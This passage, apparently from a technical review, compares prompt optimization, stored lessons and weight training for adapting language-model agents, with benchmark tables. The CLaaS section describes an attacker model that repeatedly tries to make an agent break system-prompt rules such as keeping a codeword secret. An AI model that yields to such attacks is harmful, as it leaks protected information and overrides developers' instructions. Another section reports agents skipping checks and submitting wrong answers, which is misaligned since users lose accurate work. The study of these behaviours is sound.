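3. Choose one of the prompts, taking them in turn. A reflection model reads the collected text, works out what went wrong and rewrites this prompt.
4. Run the changed version on the same three examples, and discard it unless the average score improves.
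5. Score a version that passes this check on the whole validation set and add it to the collection.

When its budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average validation score.

The choice in step 1 keeps the search from getting stuck on one approach. GEPA considers every version that has the best score on at least one validation example, except those that another version matches or beats on every example. Suppose version A solves validation examples 1, 2 and 3, version B solves only example 4, and version C solves 1 and 2. GEPA excludes C, because A solves everything C does. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best. GEPA can therefore still build on B's approach to example 4, despite B's low average. On four of the tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting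 prompts, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always revised the best version.

The starting prompt for the second search on HotpotQA was a one-line instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. In GEPA's version, the next query should target what is missing, because the first search often covers only one of the relevant subjects. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. A reflection model that is shown which documents are missing can write this rule after a few attempts, even if no query has yet followed it.

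### The results on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, whose weights are public. The tasks were HotpotQA, IFBench (obeying exact constraints on an answer), HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim), PUPA (getting help from an outside model without revealing personal information) and two sets of math problems. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

| Task | Training examples | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead | GEPA's rollouts | Written feedback for GEPA |
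|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 150 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | +19.0 | 6,871 | Documents still to find |
| IFBench | 150 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | +2.7 | 3,593 | Constraints met and missed |
| HoVer | 150 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | +13.7 | 7,051 | Documents found and missing |
| PUPA | 111 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | +5.2 | 2,426 | Separate scores for quality and privacy |
| AIME-2025 | 45 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | −6.0 | 1,839 | None described |
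| LiveBench-Math | About 120 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | +0.7 | 1,839 | None described |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | +5.9 | 3,936 | |

In the final ICLR version of their paper, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) report an average lead over GRPO of 6 percentage points, a largest lead of 19, and up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The first version reported an average lead of 10% on four tasks. Those tasks, the first four rows of the table, still average a lead of 10.1 points, so the drop comes entirely from the two added mathematics tasks.

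GRPO beat GEPA by six points on AIME-2025. The test has 30 questions, with five attempts at each, so that lead amounts to less than two questions. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the AIME score from 49.3% to 59.3% and the average over all six tasks from 53.0% to 65.2%, at a total cost of $86. OpenAI does not release that model's weights, so users could not run GRPO on it.

### What the factor of 35 measures

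The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. This is a poor example of faster learning because GRPO finished a point below the untrained model and GEPA improved on the starting prompt by only 1.7 points. The comparison also counts GRPO's whole run but counts GEPA's rollouts only until it found its best prompt, which nobody could have known was the best until the search ended.

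GEPA's full search on IFBench took 3,593 rollouts, about a seventh of GRPO's total. Across the six tasks, GRPO's full budget was between 3.4 and 13 times GEPA's. The ratio of their average budgets is about 6, which is a better summary than 35.

This ratio already counts GEPA's validation rollouts, which make up most of its totals. On HotpotQA, each change that GEPA accepts takes 306 rollouts: three to diagnose the old prompt, three to try the new one and 300 to score it on the validation set. The reflection model reads only the first three. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts.

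GRPO's 24,000 rollouts, on the other hand, were all used for training, in 500 steps of 48 rollouts each. GRPO also ran a validation check every 20 steps, which would add 7,500 rollouts if each check used 300 examples. GEPA's validation could probably use fewer rollouts. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tests variants of GEPA that score 20 prompt versions, instead of 30, on the full validation set. The best score came from one of these variants in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

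### How strong the GRPO baseline was

In the main comparison, GRPO trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter, with 12 attempts at each of four examples per step. The adapter probably did not cause the low scores. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer, and Thinking Machines Lab had already shown that much smaller adapters can match full training on mathematics.

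The other settings leave more doubt. Agrawal and colleagues tried several learning rates by hand and chose 0.00001. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), which also uses both GEPA and reinforcement learning, trained its LoRA adapters at rates 10 to 20 times higher. However, its batches contained 400 to 1,024 attempts, compared with 48 for Agrawal and colleagues, and larger batches make the gradient less noisy, which allows larger steps. Such choices can affect the result of a comparison. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) found that tuning the learning rate and batch shape can change which method of selecting training problems appears better.

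It is also unclear how often GRPO updated the weights. According to the paper, GRPO accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. That means only 25 updates in the whole run if a "step" is a training step, or about 1,200 if it is a single attempt.

The training sets were also small, so GRPO attempted each HotpotQA example about 160 times and each AIME training question more than 500 times. A developer may have only 150 examples, and in that case this evidence favors GEPA. But repeated attempts at the same questions are less useful than attempts at new ones, so the results do not show what GRPO could achieve with 24,000 rollouts on a larger training set.

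GEPA's other obvious advantage is written feedback. It beat GRPO by an average of 10.1 points on the four tasks where the grader gave written explanations with its scores, but trailed by 2.7 on the two mathematics tasks. Feedback may not account for the whole difference, because the mathematics systems also use a single prompt and have no search step to improve.

A comparison with MIPROv2, an older prompt optimizer, gives a rough idea of how much the written feedback matters. MIPROv2 searches over instructions and worked examples, relying mainly on overall scores. On the four tasks with written feedback, it averaged 55.1, compared with 51.1 for GRPO and 61.3 for GEPA. About four points of GEPA's ten-point lead over GRPO therefore seem possible without the feedback. GEPA's selection rule also contributes, because a version that always revised the best prompt averaged only 54.9 with the same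 feedback. A cleaner test would be to give GEPA only scores, or to compare it with a method such as SDPO that trains the weights on written feedback.

### Other tests and larger budgets

Tests of GEPA without a GRPO baseline suggest its results vary with the budget and the task. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), which proposes a rival optimizer, 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a budget of 250 model calls returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, 5% did, and GEPA's average score rose by 4.8 points to 71.9%. The rival optimizer scored 71.6% with 250 calls.

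On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%, according to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026). A prompt written by hand raised accuracy by 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. GEPA's prompt included rules about the expected form of an answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which turned some near misses into exact matches. Part of the gain therefore came from better answer formatting rather than better mathematics. The result comes from one optimization run, so it is unclear how often GEPA would find a prompt this good.

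Reinforcement learning outperformed GEPA when it had a much larger budget. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, including GEPA's lead author, trained Qwen3-8B on two tasks with 256 attempts per weight update. On CodeIO, where the model predicts what a Python function returns, GEPA alone raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 41.4%. On a difficult version of HoVer, GEPA raised accuracy from 2.6% to 10.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 19.7%.

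The CodeIO result took 1,100 updates, or about 280,000 attempts, nearly 12 times as many as GRPO used in the original GEPA comparison. GEPA's search was far shorter, so the two methods did not have equal resources. The scores still contradict any general claim that rewriting prompts reaches a higher final score than training weights.

### Keeping GRPO's groups but storing lessons

GEPA and GRPO differ both in how they sample attempts and in what they change. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) keeps GRPO's groups and replaces only the weight update. Training-Free GRPO makes several attempts at each problem and scores them. If some succeed and some fail, the model summarizes each attempt, explains why the better ones worked and writes a short lesson. It then adds the lesson to a library, uses it to revise an existing entry, deletes a poor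 entry or leaves the library unchanged. The library is included in the model's input on later problems. Like GRPO, the method learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same.

The main experiment ran three passes over 100 mathematics problems, with five attempts at each problem per pass. The 1,500 attempts and three updates to the library took six hours and cost about $18. Cai and colleagues estimate that using ReTool to train a 32-billion-parameter model to use code while solving problems costs about $10,000, based on 20,000 GPU hours at $0.50 each.

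The scores in percent, all with a code interpreter, show why the two costs are hard to compare:

| Model and method | Cost | AIME 2024, before / after | AIME 2025, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, stored lessons | $18 | 80.0 / 82.7 | 67.9 / 73.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, stored lessons | $4 | 29.1 / 33.5 | 19.5 / 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ReTool | $10,000 | 29.6 / 67.0 | 23.1 / 49.3 |

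DeepSeek with stored lessons beats the trained 32-billion-parameter models, as Cai and colleagues emphasize, but it already beat them without the lessons because it is a far larger and stronger model. The two 32-billion-parameter models started from similar scores, and ReTool raised one by 37 points on AIME 2024 while stored lessons raised the other by 4. The lessons cost much less per point, about $1 against $270, but the experiment gives no evidence that spending more on them would add another 30 points.

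The gains depended on attempting problems. When DeepSeek wrote the same number of lessons without attempting any, its scores fell slightly, to 79.8% and 67.3%. With one attempt per problem instead of five, learning raised the AIME 2025 score only to 69.3%, so comparing good and bad attempts helped. The model must also be able to apply the lessons. On a sample of 51 web-search questions, they raised DeepSeek's score by one question and lowered that of QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, by one. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

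Stored lessons cost less to produce than a trained model but can cost more to use. Cai and colleagues estimate that answering a problem costs $0.02 with DeepSeek and its lessons, and $0.005 with the trained 32-billion-parameter model on a busy server. At those prices, the saving on training would be used up after about 670,000 problems. A service with little traffic would never reach that number, and if it ran the trained model, it would also pay for idle hardware.

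Weight training also worsened performance outside mathematics. The ReTool model scored 18.3% on web-search questions, compared with 31.9% for the model it started from. A stored library avoids this because the user can leave out the mathematics lessons for web-search tasks.

### Retrieving past cases: Memento

A library of general lessons loses the details of each attempt. Memento, a research agent by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), instead stores cases, each of which records a task, the plan the agent followed and whether it succeeded. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves several cases, including failures, and a planning model reads them before dividing the task into smaller steps. A second model carries out those steps with search engines and other tools.

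One version of Memento retrieves the cases whose tasks are most similar in meaning. Another trains a small network, Q(s, c), to predict whether case c will help with task s. If r is 1 when the agent succeeds and 0 when it fails, training minimizes

L = −r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

This method also uses an outcome reward to update weights, but the network has only two layers, and the reward is used to evaluate a choice of cases instead of thousands of tokens. Credit assignment is therefore a much smaller problem, although success still depends on everything the agent did after retrieving the cases.

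Zhou and colleagues compared Memento with DeepResearcher, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, on seven sets of questions. Memento averaged 66.6 on F1, which measures the overlap between an answer and the reference answer, while DeepResearcher averaged 51.8. The agents again used very different models, with Memento running on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and DeepResearcher on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. On the Natural Questions set, another trained 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than Memento, 45.4 to 42.0.

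Tests that switch the case memory on and off give a better measure of its value. On kinds of questions that were not in the memory, it added 4.7 to 9.6 points. That is a worthwhile gain for an agent that leaves its language models unchanged, but smaller than the 14.8-point lead over DeepResearcher. The tests also do not measure what reinforcement learning would have added to the same models.

### Using better prompts to train the weights

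A better prompt can also help GRPO by producing successes on problems where the model otherwise fails. In *P²O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify mathematics problems that the model solves at most once in six attempts and use GEPA to evolve prompts that raise the success rate on them. They then train the weights on the resulting attempts as if the model had seen only the original question, so the finished model doesn't need the evolved prompts.

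With Qwen3-4B and 5,000 training problems, GRPO averaged 54.8% across six mathematics benchmarks with six attempts per problem, 54.9% with eight and 54.7% with twelve. Over ten passes, doubling the attempts from 300,000 to 600,000 therefore had no effect. P²O, with the model writing its own prompts, reached 63.0% using the same total number of attempts as GRPO with eight per problem. When Kimi-K2, a separate model, wrote the prompts instead, the score was 58.5%, so a stronger teacher does not explain the gain. More sampling evidently did not help with hard problems on which nearly every attempt failed.

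Tiwari and colleagues go further by improving the prompts and the weights together throughout training. Their method, Fast-Slow Training (FST), repeats a cycle:

1. GEPA takes problems from the next six training batches. Using the model's current weights, and with GPT-5.2 as the reflection model, it evolves a set of four or eight prompts.
2. Reinforcement learning makes six weight updates on those batches while the prompts stay fixed. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, divided equally among the prompts, and the algorithm compares all eight with their common average.
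3. GEPA starts again from the current prompts and the new weights.

The prompts are the "fast" part because one rewrite can change the model's behavior immediately, while the weights are the "slow" part. A close relative of GRPO updates the weights, and the baseline uses the same algorithm with a single fixed prompt.

| Task | Updates needed to match reinforcement learning's best score | Extra rollouts per update | Total rollouts saved | Fitted ceiling, reinforcement learning / FST |
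|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 3.0 times fewer | 45% | 51% | 43.0% / 47.4% |
| HoVer-hard | 3.0 times fewer | 48% | 51% | 17.3% / 25.0% |
| Mathematics | 1.4 times fewer | 18% | 16% | 46.4% / 49.2% |

Tiwari and colleagues describe FST as up to three times as sample-efficient, but that figure includes only the rollouts used for weight updates and leaves out those used by GEPA. On CodeIO, FST reached the baseline's best score with a third as many updates, but each required 1.45 times as many rollouts, so it used 1.45 / 3.0 ≈ 0.48 of the baseline's total. Each update also took twice as long (329 seconds instead of 163), so FST reached that score in about two-thirds of the time.

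FST's final performance was also better, though probably by less than the gap between the ceilings in the table, because those ceilings come from extending a fitted curve beyond the end of training. On HoVer-hard, the fitted ceiling for reinforcement learning is 17.3%, but its best measured score was 19.7%. FST's best measured score was 22.9%, so its measured lead was 3.2 points, compared with 7.7 between the fitted ceilings. On CodeIO, FST led by 43.7% to 41.4% after 1,100 updates. In shorter runs on HoVer-hard with Qwen3-32B, FST's best score was 22.3% and the baseline's was 21.0%.

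FST's advantage came from revising the prompts as the model changed. When Tiwari and colleagues ran GEPA only once, before training the weights with the resulting prompt, the model finished level with ordinary reinforcement learning, at 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard. Reinforcement learning eventually learned whatever the prompt had contributed. Giving that single GEPA run as large a budget as FST uses over 300 updates did not help.

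In a path-finding test, FST helped most directly with the problem of rare success. The model had to find the only route between two points in a network, where 24 of the starting point's 25 branches were dead ends. It earned a reward only for an exactly correct path, and initially it solved none of 50 problems in 16 attempts each. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 updates, or 64,000 attempts. With FST, the model began to earn rewards after about 50 updates. Written feedback on where each path failed helped GEPA find prompts that let the model solve a few problems, which gave the weight updates successes to reinforce.

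However, the FST model depends on its evolved prompt. On CodeIO, it scored 43.1% with that prompt after 650 updates but only 25.1% without it. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1% without an evolved prompt. Part of what FST learned was evidently stored in the prompt, so developers have to deploy the model and prompt together.

Leaving some of the learning in the prompt also seems to make later training easier. Tiwari and colleagues trained one model on mathematics with FST and another with reinforcement learning alone, then gave both 400 updates of ordinary reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard. The model first trained with reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% within 40 updates and stayed there, while the FST model did almost as well as one with no earlier training. When the earlier training was on physics instead, the difference was much smaller, 24.2% against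 19.9%. This may be because FST changes the model less. At the same reward, the FST model's KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower.

In another test, one run moved from HoVer to CodeIO to physics, with 200 updates on each. At the end, FST scored 40.6% on CodeIO and reinforcement learning scored 20.4%. Neither mixing in examples from earlier tasks nor penalizing movement away from the original model helped reinforcement learning. A single GEPA run at the start of each task raised reinforcement learning's CodeIO score to 34.2%, so about two-thirds of the gap came from having a prompt suited to the new task. Both methods kept their HoVer scores at 44% to 46%, so the gap came from learning the new task, not from forgetting the old one. With the tasks in reverse order, reinforcement learning scored higher on HoVer (49.0% against 45.6%), but FST still had the higher average over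 the three tasks (53.1% against 48.8%).

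## Streams of related tasks: adapting in context, in weights or in both

An agent in everyday use usually gets a series of different tasks in the same surroundings, such as successive bugs in one code repository, rather than one repeated game or a fixed training set. What it learns from one task may help with the next. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared in-context learning, GRPO and SDPO in this setting. Placing past attempts in the model's input helped much more than updating its weights, and doing both helped slightly more. In two other experiments, weight updates matched in-context adaptation or did far better.

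### One model in four environments

Mirtaheri and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 109 tasks: 22 xarray bugs, 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld, 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld and 44 faulty queries to one financial database. Each environment formed a separate stream, which the agent went through in five random orders, starting afresh each time.

The agent's first 16 attempts at each task determined its score, and a second round of 16 gave it more experience. A pass through all 109 tasks therefore took 109 × 32 = 3,488 attempts. SDPO made only one weight update per round, so it had a third round and took 5,232. Those totals cover several streams. GRPO had 1,408 attempts on the database and about 700 in each of the other environments, compared with the 19,200 that Feng and colleagues used on ALFWorld.

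The in-context versions replayed whole episodes, including the agent's commands, the environment's replies and the grader's final feedback. Some kept the best attempt from every round, even if it had failed, while others kept only one successful attempt per task. When the space ran out, some dropped the oldest episodes and others stopped adding new ones. Each of the four combinations of these choices ran alone, with GRPO and with SDPO. In the versions that also updated weights, the updates used attempts that the agent had made with past episodes in its input.

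The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the five orders. The in-context policy shown is the one with the highest mean. It kept only successful episodes and stopped adding them when the space was full.

| Adaptation | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
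| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| In context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| In context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| In context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

These averages cover a whole stream, including the first task, which the agent attempts before it has learned anything, so they understate the difference learning had made by the end.

In-context learning was the best single method. Even the weakest of the four policies averaged 43.5%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO. GRPO still achieved a lot for so few attempts. It doubled the success rate on ScienceWorld, where the reward gives partial credit, so a group of 16 attempts is less likely to have identical scores. Partial credit can't be the whole reason for that gain, because the database tasks also gave partial credit and GRPO gained only 4.6 points on them.

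GRPO alone scored higher only in the database environment, 33.1% against 32.7%. The two methods effectively tied there, since scores varied much more between task orders. The database stream had about twice as many tasks as the others, which gave GRPO about twice as many updates. Database episodes also had at most five turns, so each episode's score covered fewer actions. Combining the methods raised success to 36.3%, which suggests that the agent learned partly different things from each.

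The benefit of combining in-context adaptation with weight updates is less certain than the top score suggests. With the best in-context policy, adding GRPO raised the mean by 0.4 to 6.7 points in four of the five task orders and lowered it by 0.6 in the fifth. It also lowered the AppWorld score by 3.7 points. The evidence is stronger for the policy that kept failed attempts and stopped adding episodes when full. GRPO raised its mean from 43.5% to 49.8%, with a gain in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. GRPO therefore helped most with the in-context policy that performed worst on its own.

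Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested a stream of 32 bugs from the Python library scikit-learn and a stream of 64 repairs on a toxicology database, each in one order. Combining in-context learning with GRPO again came first, beating in-context learning alone by 6.4 points on the scikit-learn bugs and 4.3 points on the database repairs.

SDPO had more attempts than GRPO but did worse in every environment, and on AppWorld it lowered success by almost 13 points. It also made fewer weight updates, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal. The result is still consistent with the earlier finding that distillation alone works badly for agents that take many turns.

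### Fewer lookups, but also fewer checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that, with past episodes in its input, the agent read less repository code, looked around the laboratory less often and soon almost stopped consulting AppWorld's documentation. On the final task of one ScienceWorld ordering, the in-context agent surveyed its surroundings 1.9 times per attempt and succeeded in all 16 attempts. The GRPO agent looked around 5.1 times per attempt and succeeded in five.

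Shorter searches left more turns for the task itself. With in-context learning, a smaller share of attempts ran out of turns in all four environments, and almost none did on AppWorld. Successful attempts also got shorter, so the drop in average length didn't come only from finishing more often.

An agent that already knows how to call an app can safely skip the documentation, but it can't know from past tasks whether a new database repair works. Even so, the in-context agent increasingly submitted its repairs without running any queries first. It solved more database tasks than the unadapted agent but also submitted more wrong answers.

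Adding GRPO kept the lookups low and brought back some of the checks. On the database, the share of attempts that included a query fell at first, as it did with in-context learning alone, then recovered towards the unadapted agent's level as training continued. The agent also more often ran the same test before and after editing code in xarray, read data back after changing it in AppWorld, and inspected materials after heating or cooling had begun in melting-point experiments.

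One AppWorld task asked the agent to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In an example from Mirtaheri and colleagues, the in-context agent requested $31.25 from each of three roommates and submitted at once. The agent also trained with GRPO calculated the correct share, $29.75, and read back all three requests before submitting. It passed in all 16 attempts, while the agent using in-context learning alone passed in 10.

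They suggest that stored episodes encourage shortcuts, while GRPO discourages shortcuts that earn a lower reward on the current task. SDPO may not correct them because its teacher also has extra information in its input, so the teacher can favor an answer without first gathering the evidence. Kim and colleagues had found a similar problem in mathematics, where the student copied its teacher's confidence.

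Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the checks caused the extra successes, and some of their examples give reason for caution. On one database task, the unadapted and GRPO agents always ran a query and the in-context agent never did, but all of them failed because the grader expected an order of rows that the task didn't specify. On another, the agent with GRPO and stored episodes ran a query in all 16 attempts and passed twice, while the agent with SDPO and stored episodes never ran one and passed six times. A query can confirm that a repair runs and returns a plausible number but still miss a mistake in its logic. A better test would require checks in some runs and block them in others.

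### One attempt per scenario: CLaaS

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that meets each scenario only once, as in most live conversations. Its system, "continual learning as a service", updates a LoRA adapter in the background while the agent keeps working.

The scenarios test whether an agent obeys its system prompt, the developer's instructions that take priority over a user's requests. Each prompt contains several rules, such as keeping a codeword secret and writing in formal English. A second model plays the user and tries to make the agent break a rule. It can send up to three messages and gets feedback after each failure to improve the next attack. The agent earns 1 for a response that obeys every rule and 0 otherwise. The unadapted agent, Qwen3-8B, withstood 54.3% of attacks when the attacker was allowed one message, but only 27.2% when it was allowed three.

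Fallah and colleagues ran the agent through 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20. They couldn't use GRPO with only one episode per scenario, so they tested PPO, SDPO and REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE that normalizes rewards and has no critic. The in-context agent kept feedback from earlier scenarios in its system prompt, up to 20,000 tokens in total.

The table shows the percentage of attacks withstood. The scores on unseen scenarios are averages over tests run after each of the first four blocks. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from an earlier block's best score to its final score.

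| Method | Unseen scenarios | All scenarios, after training | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | 27.2 | |
| In context | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

SDPO finished with three times the success rate of in-context learning after only 100 scenarios. Its final score includes scenarios it had trained on, so its 61.2% on unseen scenarios is better evidence of general improvement. On unseen scenarios, PPO's lead over in-context learning also shrinks, from 25 points to 9.

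### Reusing old episodes

Training on so few scenarios required using each response more than once. CLaaS stores responses and their rewards in a replay buffer, a collection of recent experience. Once the buffer holds 32 responses, the training process repeatedly draws a random batch of 32 and updates the adapter. A response can be drawn again until it reaches a maximum age, measured in weight updates. If the buffer holds B responses and each stays for A updates, training uses each one about

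32 × A / B

times. With 160 responses and a maximum age of 25, that is about five times. Unlike PPO's usual passes through a single batch, the buffer mixes older and newer responses in every update.

Fallah and colleagues varied the maximum age and measured the final percentage of attacks withstood:

| Maximum age in updates | 1 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 31.2 | 35.8 | 43.9 | Training collapsed |
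| SDPO | 45.3 | 52.1 | 68.4 | 75.2 |

With almost no reuse of responses, REINFORCE++ improved on the unadapted model by only four points. Reusing responses for up to 25 updates raised the gain to nearly 17 points from the same 100 scenarios. Discarding episodes too soon can therefore account for much of the data that a policy gradient method needs.

The collapse at 50 shows the limit of the clipped ratios that correct for old data, which work only while the old and new policies remain close. Fallah and colleagues attribute SDPO's greater tolerance to its teacher, whose weights change slowly and provide a steadier reference. Training was also sensitive to the learning rate and collapsed within one or two blocks when it was too high.

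Waiting time was less of a problem. An update took 5 to 10 seconds on one GPU while another GPU ran the next scenario, which took 30 to 60 seconds.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

In-context learning added about 20 points in the experiments of Mirtaheri and colleagues but slightly lowered the final score in those of Fallah and colleagues. Fallah and colleagues used a much weaker version that stored attackers' messages and the grader's feedback but not the agent's own responses, so it contained no examples of a successful defense. Mirtaheri and colleagues replayed whole episodes in almost four times as much space, and their best policy kept only successful episodes.

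The tasks also differ in what an agent can learn from earlier ones. Fixing earlier bugs in xarray can teach it where code is and how to run the tests. In the adversarial scenarios, each prompt combines its rules differently, and an attacker succeeds by getting the agent to break any one of them. The main lesson that carries over is to keep following the system prompt. SDPO includes this lesson in the feedback it gives the teacher after a failure, which says that the user's message was an attack and that the system instructions take absolute priority. Learning one such lesson from 100 scenarios is easier than learning to repair a database.

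Fallah and colleagues also tried many learning rates and replay ages for the weight updates, but their list of tuned settings includes none for the in-context agent. A stronger in-context baseline might have closed much of the gap, so their results are good evidence that weight updates can work with one attempt per scenario, but weaker evidence that adapting in context couldn't have worked.

### Learning from people's corrections

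Human corrections contain far more information than a pass or fail. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people to complete 20 tasks each with an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B. Fifteen people worked on abstracts for research papers and fifteen on data visualizations. In each group, five people had an agent that adapted in context, five had one that adapted its weights and five had one that didn't adapt.

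The agent produced a first version on its own. The person could then send messages, edit the file, change the agent's plan or correct the grading criteria, and the two continued until the person was satisfied. A language model turned these interventions into more criteria. The agent's score was the share of the final criteria that its first version met, so the score reflected only what the agent had learned from earlier tasks.

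To adapt the agent in context, Wang and colleagues had a separate model summarize each session as facts, preferences and step-by-step procedures. To adapt its weights, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In each pair, the better output was the final version from the session, rewritten as if the agent had produced it in one go, and the worse one was the agent's first version.

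The scores are percentages of criteria met. The last column covers 30 new tasks on which the agents received no help.

| Adaptation and task | First version, unadapted / adapted | Final version with human help | New tasks, unadapted / adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In context, abstracts | 81.7 / 85.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 / 93.5 |
| In weights, abstracts | 82.8 / 86.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 / 93.0 |
| In context, visualizations | 77.0 / 86.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 / 92.1 |
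| In weights, visualizations | 69.0 / 81.1 | 93.8 | 86.2 / 91.2 |

Different people worked with the two kinds of agent and set different criteria, so the gains are easier to compare than the scores. Both methods closed about half of the gap between the unadapted agent's first version and the final version with human help. On the new tasks, weight updates raised scores by 5.0 points in both areas, while in-context adaptation raised them by 3.3 and 2.2. Each group had five people, so that difference may be due as much to the participants as to the methods.

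Weight adaptation had a clearer advantage in the number of tokens used at inference. It used 62.6% fewer input tokens than in-context adaptation on abstracts and 88.3% fewer on visualizations, because the agent did not have to read accumulated notes. Its outputs were 9.1% shorter than the unadapted agent's on abstracts and 4.4% shorter on visualizations, while the in-context agent's were 20.1% and 6.1% longer. These figures exclude training.

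The weight updates worked after so few sessions because the person provided finished examples, so the agent didn't have to find solutions by trial and error. In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues also tried REINFORCE with a single score per attempt, but the agent rarely found good solutions by itself, and its scores stayed between 0.3 and 0.4 out of 1. Learning from examples did require a person to spend time on every task, which a test suite doesn't.

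Written feedback captured only part of what people had to teach. Wang and colleagues took recordings from people whose agent had not adapted, and built one set of notes from all of a person's actions and another from messages alone. On visualizations, the notes from all actions raised the score from 66.4% to 75.6%, while the notes from messages raised it to 68.0%. People apparently found many corrections easier to make in the file than to describe.

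### Facts in context and habits in weights

One explanation for the mixed results is that context is better suited to facts about an environment, such as how to call an app, and weights to habits, such as checking an answer before submitting it. Tiwari and colleagues built Fast-Slow Training on a similar division, with task-specific information in the prompt and general reasoning in the weights. The explanation fits the finding that stored episodes reduced lookups while GRPO restored checks, and it fits the adversarial scenarios, where a single habit mattered in every conversation.

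Another experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues counts against the idea that stored episodes mainly supply facts about their own environment. They took final agents that had used both GRPO and stored episodes, separated the episodes from the adapter, and tested each in the other environments. Episodes from each of the other three environments raised success on xarray bugs. A record of melting chocolate contains no facts about a Python library, but it could still teach the agent habits such as proceeding efficiently and finishing within its turns. On AppWorld, however, episodes from other environments lowered success.

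If the adapters contained general habits, they should have worked well in other environments, but their results there were mixed. These tests used agents from only one task order, so they can't show how often such transfers would help.

The policy that kept failures and stopped adding episodes when full raised average success from 13.4% to 35.6%, even though the agent's input at the end of an xarray stream contained attempts at only about three of the 21 earlier bugs. Facts about three bugs could hardly cover a large library, so here too much of the benefit probably came from seeing how a complete attempt proceeds.

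Mirtaheri and colleagues also retested the agents on the tasks they had learned from, with either the adapter or the stored episodes removed. On xarray, one agent solved 43.8% with both, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the stored episodes alone. On AppWorld, the stored episodes alone preserved most of the agent's performance, while the adapter alone did worse than the original model. The AppWorld result fits the idea that context holds the facts. The xarray result is harder to interpret because the agent had already trained on these bugs and may have memorized parts of the solutions in its weights.

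Wang and colleagues found no such division of labor in the human-agent study. When they grouped the criteria that each adapted agent had learned to meet on abstracts, the proportions were similar for context and weights. Both agents readily learned explicit conventions, such as word limits and consistent terminology, but had more trouble with framing a research problem and choosing the right level of detail. Learning seems to have depended more on how easily a person could state a lesson than on whether the agent stored it in context or in weights.

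*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested facts more directly, with 500 facts per stage that had changed between two snapshots of Wikipedia. GEPA, which can write new facts into the prompt, scored highest on changed facts, as the explanation would predict. But its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Many of the recorded changes were only differences in formatting, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers.

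A cleaner version in the paper's appendix removed the formatting changes and gave partial credit. Most methods then neither learned the changed facts nor damaged knowledge of the others. The exceptions both updated the weights: GRPO and a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. (The paper calls the latter SDPO, but it is different from the self-distillation method of that name.) These two methods each scored about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. This small gain comes from one run, but it goes against the idea that facts belong in context.

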